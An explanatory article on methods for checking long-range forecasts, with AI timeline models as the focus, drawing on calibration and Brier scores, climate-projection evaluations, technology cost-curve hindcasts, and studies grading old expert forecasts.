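# Checking long-range forecasts against events: how AI timeline models are tested and revised

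## What can be checked before a forecast's date arrives

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as the ability to do the work of an AI company's programmers. Some people forecast by judgement alone, while others build a timeline model, which turns stated assumptions (how fast computing power grows, how much of it the milestone needs) into a probability for every possible date. Many of those dates are decades away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, counts forecasts beyond five years as long-term and treats how to validate them as an open question, because they take so long to verify.

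People can find weaknesses in a forecast for 2050 by 2026. The forecast makes assumptions about quantities measured every year, it usually implies something about the years in between, and its method can be tested on old data.

### Dates, probabilities and single events

A timeline model outputs a probability distribution over dates. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2060. Its median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, is 2040. People tend to quote only the median, which makes the forecast sound far more definite than it is, since the model also gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 20% chance of no arrival by 2060. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, so if this forecast was made in 2020, the lead time to its median is 20 years.

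A forecast resolves when events show whether it was right, which requires precise wording. Vagueness is one of several obstacles to grading old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of AI that matches people across most intellectual work, reports that rephrasing a question can also shift the median answer by decades.

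A single outcome, even an unambiguous one, is usually weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance. When Trump won, many people concluded that the forecasts had failed, but Silver, as Big Think recounts, defended his model as a success because it had given Trump a real chance. His defense was reasonable, since events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. The result would favor a rival forecast of 60% over Silver's, but only by a factor of two. A single event can come close to refuting a forecast only if the forecaster put the probability near 0% or 100%, and timeline models rarely do that for any particular decade.

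The alternative is to judge many forecasts together by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Judging calibration takes many events. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) considers ten independent events, each with a forecast probability of 0.7. The standard error of the success rate is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10} \approx 0.14$, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with good calibration.

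Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, worked out how long a forecaster who calls three elections in four correctly would need to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit tossing a coin. The answer is 24 elections, or 96 years. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time it is 559 elections. Using the fifty state results helps less than it seems to, because a polling error in one state tends to recur in the others. If $N$ results in each of $T$ elections have errors with correlation $\rho$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the measured accuracy is

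$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

Adding states shrinks only the first term. With fifty states, one election and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $0.51\sigma^2$, about the same as with two independent results.

*It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* (Berry, 2024) disputes the conclusion that this takes millennia and argues that a variety of statistical methods can evaluate them sooner. But elections recur, while an AI milestone arrives only once. Forecasts on fifty shorter-term questions about AI progress in the same year will have correlated errors, since a general speed-up would push most of the answers the same way.

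### Scores and baselines

Scores put a number on this kind of comparison. The most common one for probabilities goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form now usual, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $x_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

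$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 60% and 10% to three events and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, so the score is about 0.14. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

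Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty, where lower is better. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

A Brier score alone is almost no guide to skill, though, because some things are much easier to predict than others. Brier's example had ten forecasts of rain, which score 0.095 in the modern form (his published figures are twice as large because he added up the rain and no-rain columns). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The forecasts in the example cut that error by a bit more than half. In a desert where it rains one day in fifty, anyone can score 0.02 by saying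 2% every morning, and 0.095 would be a very poor score.

A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast has to beat. Forecasters often report a skill score, the fractional improvement over the baseline, as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) does for several weather models. The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast appears skillful. For a quantity that has grown steadily for years, "the trend continues" is a harder baseline to beat than "no change", so a timeline model that beats only "no change" has been shown only to account for the growth.

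Forecasts need to be informative as well as calibrated. In a place where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Statisticians therefore also want sharpness, meaning that the forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes. The weather paper adopts an aim from earlier work, "maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". A timeline that spreads its probability thinly from 2030 to 2100 is hard to prove wrong, but it gives a planner little to work with.

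### Inputs, structure and output

Most of what can be tested early is part of the forecast itself. A structured forecast has inputs, the numbers fed to the model, and a structure, the rules that turn them into an output. *Forecasting with regression*, a section of a statistics textbook, gives a small example in which the quarterly percentage growth of US consumption equals 0.55 plus 0.28 times the percentage growth of personal income. Income growth is the input and the equation is the structure. If income grows by 0.72%, the output is consumption growth of 0.75%.

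AI timeline models mostly take their inputs from computing. A FLOP (floating point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer, and training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. Hardware price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. At $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, a budget of \$100 million pays for a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Because these numbers vary so widely, people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

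Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and the yearly reduction is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of effective compute. A compute-based timeline model essentially estimates when developers will be able to afford the effective compute required for the milestone.

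Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than spending or chip prices. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the definition depends on which benchmark sets the "level of performance". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gathers published estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He attributes much of the gain to better training data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word for it.

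### Four checks

The simplest check is to compare a forecast's inputs with later data. A forecaster who assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years can look up what companies spent. This can reveal a wrong input within a few years, long before the forecast's date. It cannot show that the output is wrong, because errors in different inputs may cancel out. The input that often matters most, the amount of compute the milestone needs, cannot be checked this way until the milestone arrives.

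A second check is to rerun the model with observed inputs, which separates errors in the inputs from errors in the model's structure. The textbook calls a forecast *ex ante* if it uses only the information available at the time, and *ex post* if it uses the inputs' actual values. Suppose an economist expected income to grow by 0.72% and forecast consumption growth of 0.75%, but income grew by 2%. Rerunning the equation with the actual income figure gives consumption growth of 1.11%. If consumption grew by about that much, the economist misjudged income and the equation was fine. If it grew by 0.3%, the equation may be wrong. One quarter would not be enough to tell, because the 95% interval around the original forecast runs from −0.45% to 1.94%. The test is also invalid if anyone refits the equation on data from the forecast period.

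Climate research relies heavily on this distinction. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, treat a projection as a conditional forecast, which holds only if emissions and other influences on the climate follow an assumed path. They argue that physicists can't be expected to foresee economic growth, so a fair test looks at how much warming a model produced for a given change in those influences. That test can be uncertain too, because scientists are still unsure how strong the actual influences were, chiefly because of aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the planet (RealClimate, 2019).

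Rerunning a model with corrected inputs tests less for AI timelines than for climate. A climate modeller can compare the rerun with a measured temperature, but an AI timeline model rerun in 2026 gives another future date, which can't yet be checked. The rerun shows how much of the original forecast depended on the faulty inputs, but it doesn't test the model's structure. It also doesn't help anyone who planned around the original forecast, because they acted on the wrong date whichever part of the model caused the error.

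A hindcast tests a forecasting method without waiting for future events. The tester gives the method only the data up to some past date, say 2018, and compares its forecast for the following years with what happened. Repeating this from many starting dates yields a set of results in an afternoon, and the tester can also supply the true inputs for the forecast years. However, the people who designed the method already knew the history. Carbon Brief's *How well have climate models projected global warming* notes that climate modellers do not fit their models to past temperatures, but their knowledge of those temperatures can inform their choices. Similarly, an AI researcher who picks a growth curve in 2026 has already seen a decade of growth. A hindcast can therefore expose a bad method, but passing one is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in advance. Human-level AI has also not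 yet arrived, so a hindcast can test a model's trends but not the final step from the trend to the milestone.

Forecasters can also score a model's intermediate predictions. If a model with a median of 2040 implies a certain benchmark result by 2027, they can record that prediction now, before hindsight can affect it, and score it against a baseline in 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It cites a competition held from 2011 to 2015 and sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in which tracking people's accuracy identified forecasters who substantially outperformed the baselines. It also says that nobody has yet worked out how to extend the method to long lead times. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmarks very well and still have no idea how much compute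 a transformed economy requires. Short-range questions test a long-range forecast only to the extent that their answers depend on the main assumptions behind it.

### Moving belief between two models

Evidence from any of these checks should shift the odds between two models by a standard rule, which multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of the probabilities the models gave the data. If the data had probability 0.6 under model A and 0.2 under model B, this ratio, called the Bayes factor, is 3. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace it to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Someone who thought the models equally likely to be right should now hold odds of 3 to 1 for A, a probability of 75%. Someone who favoured B by 4 to 1 should now hold odds of 3 to 4 for A, still leaning towards B. The ratio compares the two models only with each other. If the data were very unlikely under both,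 with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio would still be 3, but it would be sensible to look for a third model.

The outcome of a forecast may shift the odds between two forecasters only slightly. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano settled on about 8% and Yudkowsky on at least 16%. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16%, a gold medal by 2025 favours his forecast two to one. Four years without one favour Christiano's by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

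When both models give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Rival AI timelines are usually in this position. For example, two models might both predict that training compute will grow fourfold a year until 2029. One puts the milestone in 2032 because its builder thinks a modest amount of compute will suffice, and the other puts it in 2055 because its builder thinks the requirement is far higher. Three years of fourfold growth would match both models' predictions and leave the 23-year disagreement unchanged. Reducing that disagreement requires finding a quantity on which the two models differ now.

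The same reasoning applies to a single model over time. Gelman and colleagues describe the martingale property: on average, the direction of a sound forecast's revisions should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. A median date can still move later as time passes without any error in the forecast. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, with a median at the end of 2036. If five years pass without the milestone and nothing else changes, the median moves to the middle of 2039. This shift is consistent with the martingale property because the model also gave a 25% chance that the milestone would arrive in those five years, which would have moved the date earlier. But repeated revisions in one direction, each larger than the passage of time alone requires, suggest that the forecaster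 was slow to account for available evidence.

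## Climate projections and technology cost curves tested on later data

Researchers have systematically tested climate projections and technology cost forecasts against later data. Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and enough years have passed to compare the early ones with measured temperatures. Yearly prices for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, go back decades, so researchers can apply a forecasting rule to earlier prices and check the results against later ones thousands of times.

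### Warming as published and warming per unit of forcing

Scientists measure the combined effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate as radiative forcing, the extra energy they supply to the climate system in watts per square metre. A climate projection takes forcing as its input, and its structure is the physics of how the climate responds.

Hausfather and colleagues collected 17 projections, 14 from eleven papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the first three reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. They ran each comparison from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the model run. Starting at publication meant that no modeller could have tuned a model to the test data. They left a projection from the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of data left too much uncertainty to conclude much.

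The first test compared the 17 projections of warming with five records of measured temperature. A projection counted as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

For eight of the 17 projections, though, the assumed forcing grew significantly faster or slower than the best estimates of what happened. So Hausfather and colleagues also worked out how much each model warmed per unit of forcing, and did the same for the real climate. They regressed the temperature change $\Delta T$ on the change in man-made forcing $\Delta F$, and multiplied the slope by $F_{2\times}$, the 3.7 watts per square metre that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds:

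$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

Transient climate response (TCR) is roughly the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5 watts per square metre, and the world then warmed by 0.5°C on an increase of 1.2. The projection was 20% too warm, but the implied TCR is 1.48°C for the model and 1.54°C for the real climate. The model's sensitivity was therefore about right, and the error came from the assumed emissions.

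By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The calculation serves much the same purpose as rerunning a model with observed inputs, which analysts have also tried with AI timeline models, but it doesn't require running the code of a 1970s climate model. It assumes that temperature responds roughly linearly to forcing. That assumption fails when forcing jumps, so the calculation leaves out volcanic eruptions, and it is less accurate when forcing rises very fast, because the oceans take time to warm.

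The 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA shows the strengths and limits of the method. It featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress, and critics have attacked it for projecting too much warming. Scenario A assumed high emissions, C assumed drastic cuts, and B, which Hansen thought "perhaps the most plausible", fell in between. The skill scores in the table compare projections with a baseline of no change in temperature, and a perfect projection scores 1.

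| Scenario | Growth in forcing compared with observed | Warming over time | Skill | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster | too high | 0.38 | consistent | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster | too high | 0.48 | consistent | 0.79 |
| C | roughly flat forcing after 2000 | too low | 0.66 | too high | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. Much of the excess came from the forcing, because Hansen's group expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as CFCs) than the atmosphere received. If forcing grew 27% too fast and temperature 54% too fast, the model still warmed by roughly a fifth more per unit of forcing than the real climate did. That difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates, but describing the 1988 projection as right except for its emissions still slightly overstates its accuracy.

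Scenario C used the same model and physics as A and B, but unlike them it fails the comparison of warming per unit of forcing. Its forcing stopped growing after 2000, while the simulated oceans would have kept warming in response to earlier emissions, which inflates the ratio of warming to forcing. The comparison is meant to correct for wrong forcing inputs, but it works less well the further those inputs were from reality.

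The average skill score was 0.69 whether Hausfather and colleagues scored the projections on temperature alone or on warming per unit of forcing. Some projections, such as Hansen's A and B, scored much higher on the second measure, but several from the 1970s scored lower because they had reached the right temperature through two offsetting errors. Their models left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans and had the atmosphere adjust to new forcing at once, which made the response too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection has the second-best skill score of the 17 on temperature alone, 0.91, and one of the three worst on warming per unit of forcing, 0.41.

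The figure of 14 out of 17 also calls for some caution. A projection passes if the interval for the difference includes zero, so less precise measurements make passing easier, and scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature. For Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection, the uncertainty range of the skill score runs from 0.57 to 0.99 on temperature and from −0.11 to 0.94 on warming per unit of forcing. The skill scores also use a baseline of no change. That was reasonable in 1970, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades. By 2001, a baseline that continued the recent warming would have been much harder to beat, and the skill scores do not include that comparison.

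Even so, the projections as a group did well, and Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that they systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. Most of them overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million, so their success did not depend on good emissions forecasts. The modelled relationship between forcing and warming held up better than the models' inputs.

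### Cost falling with time or with production

Physics limits how much a climate model's structure can vary. Technology forecasters have no comparable theory and mostly rely on one of two rules of thumb. The better known comes from Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is a rule that the cost of one unit of a technology, after inflation, falls by a constant percentage each year:

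$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-at}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting cost, $t$ the number of years and $a$ the rate of decline. Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936 from data on aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls with cumulative production $x$, the total number of units ever made:

$$p = b\,x^{-w}.$$

The constant $b$ sets the scale, and $w$ sets how much a doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost. With $w = 0.32$, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. People often attribute this decline to learning by doing.

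Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two laws and four related rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They used every series they could find that recorded both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years. The longest covered 39 years.

For each technology and each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each rule to the earlier data by ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a line through points, then forecast the cost in every later year on record. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual cost, so a forecast three times too high counts the same for a cheap product as for an expensive one. Forecasts from neighbouring starting years share most of their data, so their errors are correlated.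 They used a statistical model of the errors to allow for this before ranking the rules.

They dropped one rule early because it fitted the past well but forecast the future badly, which is usually a sign that a formula has too many adjustable parameters for the data. That rule combined time and cumulative production. Of the remaining five, Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind, losing ground mainly at long lead times. A rule based on each year's production alone did worse at short lead times. For all five, the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with lead time, typically by 2.5% a year. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

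The narrow lead of Wright's law is an *ex post* result, because the hindcast used information that a real forecaster would not have. Moore's law needs only the date, but Wright's law needs cumulative production in the year being forecast, and the hindcast supplied the true figure. The authors acknowledge that a real forecast would have to predict production as well, as someone using Wright's law in 1985 would have had to do.

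The near tie has a simple explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, so that $x = x_0 e^{gt}$. Putting this into Wright's law gives

$$p = b\,x_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt},$$

which is Moore's law with $a = wg$. Nagy and colleagues checked this on their 62 technologies. In almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the value of $w$ they measured was close to $a/g$. With solar panels, for example, if costs fall by about 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years, then one forecaster can report a 10% fall per year and another a 27% fall per doubling, and both have described the same curve.

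A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), reached a similar result. Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's, and in the vast majority of cases the two erred in the same direction by a similar amount. Settling which law forecasts better would take hindcasts on technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially. Nagy and colleagues had almost none of these, so more hindcasts on the same kind of data will not settle the question.

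The laws make very different predictions about the future, though. If governments paid for a rapid expansion of solar power, prices would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

### How forecast error grows with lead time

Ranking the rules does not tell a planner how wrong the better one is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for that. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Each year it changes by a constant drift $\mu$, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock $n_t$:

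$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The shocks have a standard deviation $K$. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so the shocks are permanent and accumulate over longer forecasts.

The forecaster averages the $m$ most recent yearly changes to estimate the drift, and extends it from today's cost for $\tau$ years, the lead time. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the error in the logarithm of the cost and $\hat K$ the estimate of $K$ from the same $m$ changes, the expected value of $(\mathcal{E}/\hat K)^2$ is

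$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\;\tau\left(1+\frac{\tau}{m}\right).$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms, $\tau$ and $\tau^2/m$. The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, which forecasters cannot predict from past data. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows with the square of the lead time because even a small error in the slope makes the forecast more wrong each year. The fraction in front corrects for estimating the noise from few observations.

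With 15 years of past changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, $m = 15$ and $\tau = 20$. The two terms add up to $20 + 400/15 \approx 46.7$, the correction is $14/12 \approx 1.17$, and the product is about 54.4. The square root is 7.4, so the typical error is 7.4 times an ordinary year's fluctuation. (Fifteen annual prices contain only 14 changes, which would make it 7.6.) A 30-year record reduces the ratio to 6.0, and even with an infinitely long record it would be 4.5. Once the lead time exceeds the length of the record, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the error than future shocks do.

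Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using only six years of prices for each forecast and lead times of up to 20 years. That gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with lead time in the way the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. The cause appears to be that shocks tend to persist: a year in which the cost falls unusually fast makes another such year more likely. They added a parameter $\theta$ for this persistence. If $S$ stands for $\tau(1+\tau/m)$, the expected squared error becomes

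$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left[S+\frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\,S-1\right)\right].$$

When $\theta$ is zero, this reduces to the first formula.

With $\theta = 0.63$, the formula matched the errors at nearly all lead times. That value was chosen to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, although a single number had to fit thousands of forecasts across 20 lead times. Averaging the persistence of the individual price series directly gave a lower value, about 0.25, which made the formula understate the errors.

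In the same example, this correction raises the typical error from 7.4 to about 10 times a year's fluctuation. The formula is approximate for records this short. The table applies the formula to the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for four technologies. The last column is the typical error divided by the yearly trend, which is roughly how many years early or late a forecast price would arrive.

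| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly noise $K$ | Cost fall over 20 years if the trend holds | Typical error in the cost | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 7-fold | 4.5-fold | 15 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 22,000-fold | 11-fold | 5 years |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 8,100-fold | 44-fold | 8 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 109,000-fold | 24-fold | 5 to 6 years |

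Solar panels look like the easiest of the four technologies to forecast if errors are measured in price, but they are much the hardest if errors are measured in years, because their price falls so slowly that a moderate error takes many years to make up. The error in years is the one that matters for an AI timeline. If the price of a FLOP behaves like the price of a transistor or a memory chip, a modeller who extrapolates it for 20 years from a 15-year record should expect the forecast date for a given price to be five to eight years too early or too late, from this input alone.

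The test probably makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear power. They made that selection using the full record, but a forecaster in 1975 could not have known which improving technologies would later stall. The forecasts also appear slightly optimistic at long lead times, when progress tended to be slower than predicted. The difference could be chance at lead times up to 11 years. Beyond that there was some evidence of a real bias, based on much less data.

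Over longer periods, forecasts that assume exponential improvement may instead underestimate progress in computing. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

### What energy forecasters did with the method

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied the error method to Wright's law to study how fast to replace fossil fuels. They hindcast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water), using actual deployment figures for the forecast years. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% intervals. The electrolyzer forecasts, based on a short and erratic price record, were less accurate, but their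 intervals were wide enough to cover the actual costs. The team concluded from the resulting forecasts that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping a fossil-fuel system.

They compared these hindcasts with the output of integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and inform the IPCC's reports. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Over the decade, costs fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% under the average projection.

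The 2,905 projections are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from nine teams with similar methods, whose errors were not independent. The teams also did not intend their projections as forecasts, though policymakers relied on them. Many of the models already used Wright's law, which has a good record, but Way and colleagues attribute the errors to assumptions the modellers added that looked cautious. These were limits on how quickly solar power could spread and floor costs below which its price could not fall. Prices repeatedly fell below those floors. The limits had a sensible purpose, which was to stop the models building solar power faster than anyone thought physically plausible, but they had no empirical support and always pushed the result towards expensive solar power.

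Way and colleagues report that a simple extrapolation published in 2010, which used Wright's law without error bars, came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any projection the integrated assessment teams or the International Energy Agency made at the time. Solar power is a favourable example, though, because they also note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed about the same, while a small group improves exponentially for decades. Extrapolation works well within that group, but it is harder to judge whether a technology belongs to it.

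### The objection that passing tests cannot verify a model

Some philosophers and earth scientists question how much these successes can establish. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing it to be true. Their main examples are groundwater models that US agencies were using to judge whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste.

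The argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything relevant to it. A model of an aquifer is open because its inputs are incompletely known and things outside it can interfere. The example given is an author's promise to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, and a visitor finds the author out. The promise was sincere, but the author's mother had died. Finding the author at home would not prove that it was raining either, since authors sometimes work on sunny days too. In the same way, a wrong model can produce a correct prediction. Several different models may give the same output, and two errors in one model may cancel, often with no way for the modeller to find out.

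Oreskes and colleagues do accept that observations can confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and that confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. Their strongest evidence that confirmation can mislead is a review of five groundwater models that hydrologists had fitted to past data and later checked against what followed. None had predicted accurately. In some cases the modellers had misunderstood the system, and in others they had not anticipated changes in conditions. Several had used records too short to show the natural range of conditions.

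The evidence for climate models answers part of this objection. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the 17 old projections that current models get things right "for mostly the right reasons". That conclusion depends on the comparison of warming per unit of forcing, which exposed cancelling errors in the 1970s models that a check on temperature alone had missed. Modellers can therefore sometimes detect cancelling errors if they can measure an intermediate quantity, but they cannot rule them out. Errors within the response to forcing, for example in clouds and in ocean heat uptake, could still offset each other in the global average.

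Farmer and Lafond's approach answers the objection differently because it does not require the model to be true. They tested whether a random walk correctly describes technological change, but most of the price series were too short to tell. They could still measure how wrong the model's forecasts tend to be. For someone deciding whether to build a solar plant, a known error rate may be more useful than a verified theory. But an error rate from past technologies applies to a new forecast only if the new case resembles the old ones, and Oreskes and colleagues would say that nobody can verify that it does. The hydrologists who matched their models to past data relied on the same assumption.

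Part of the dispute is over what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that ecologists had variously called validation essential, possible and impossible, and he counted Oreskes and colleagues among those who thought it impossible. They are right about every forecast in this field and most others if validation means proof. But it can also mean evidence that a method has been accurate enough for a stated purpose over a stated range of lead times. The technology hindcasts provide such evidence for unit costs up to about 20 years ahead, and the old climate projections provide it for global temperature over periods of 16 to 40 years.

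## Expert forecasts ten years ahead and more

Researchers can hindcast Moore's law because the rule uses only the prices they put into it, but an economist asked today to forecast the year 2000 from the standpoint of 1975 already knows what happened. To find out how well experts forecast decades ahead, researchers need predictions written down decades ago, and they can't go back and improve those predictions.

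### Seven reasons why old forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. He concluded, for seven reasons, that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises.

The most basic problem in checking long-range forecasts is vague wording. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a data store with "wide access". Another from the same year predicted that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could mean machines that beat people at chess or machines that can only pass IQ tests. A third predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Other forecasters of the period gave figures that anyone can check against the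 records. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000. A 1977 forecast gave American cars an average of 27 to 29 miles per gallon in the same year, and a 1980 forecast had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check if nobody kept the right records. According to a 1967 forecast, the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Analysts who tried to check it found two sources, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

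Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but overconfident if they were 90% confident. Verbal descriptions of likelihood are a poor substitute for numbers. In notes to Muehlhauser's post, Open Philanthropy repeats a story about the 1961 plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

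Most of the old exercises offer no baseline, so a good record may only show that the forecasters chose easy questions. The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Where one method seemed to beat another, forecasters had not been randomly assigned to methods, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Muehlhauser also doubts the exercises' relevance because the questions and the forecasters' training differed from those at Open Philanthropy.

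Current AI timeline models avoid some of these faults because they state probabilities and dates. But the problem of relevance is worse for them, because an old forecast of car mileage or female employment has little in common with a forecast of when machines will be able to do most intellectual work. Open Philanthropy has tried to build a better record of its own. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) shows the form its staff fill in, with a claim, a probability, a date and, later, a score of true, false or not assessed. But Muehlhauser admitted that many of the organisation's predictions were too vague to judge.

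### Studies that graded old technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to futurology, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. One of Kahn's biographers called their book, *The Year 2000*, the most important single work in the field (Open Philanthropy 2017). Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Their forecasts about computers and communication did better, with about 80% correct.

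That exception is relevant to AI forecasting, but it has two possible explanations. Kahn and Wiener may have understood computing better than other fields, or computers may have improved so steadily that they were easier to forecast. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they have no baseline. They also depend on how generously the panel read loose wording.

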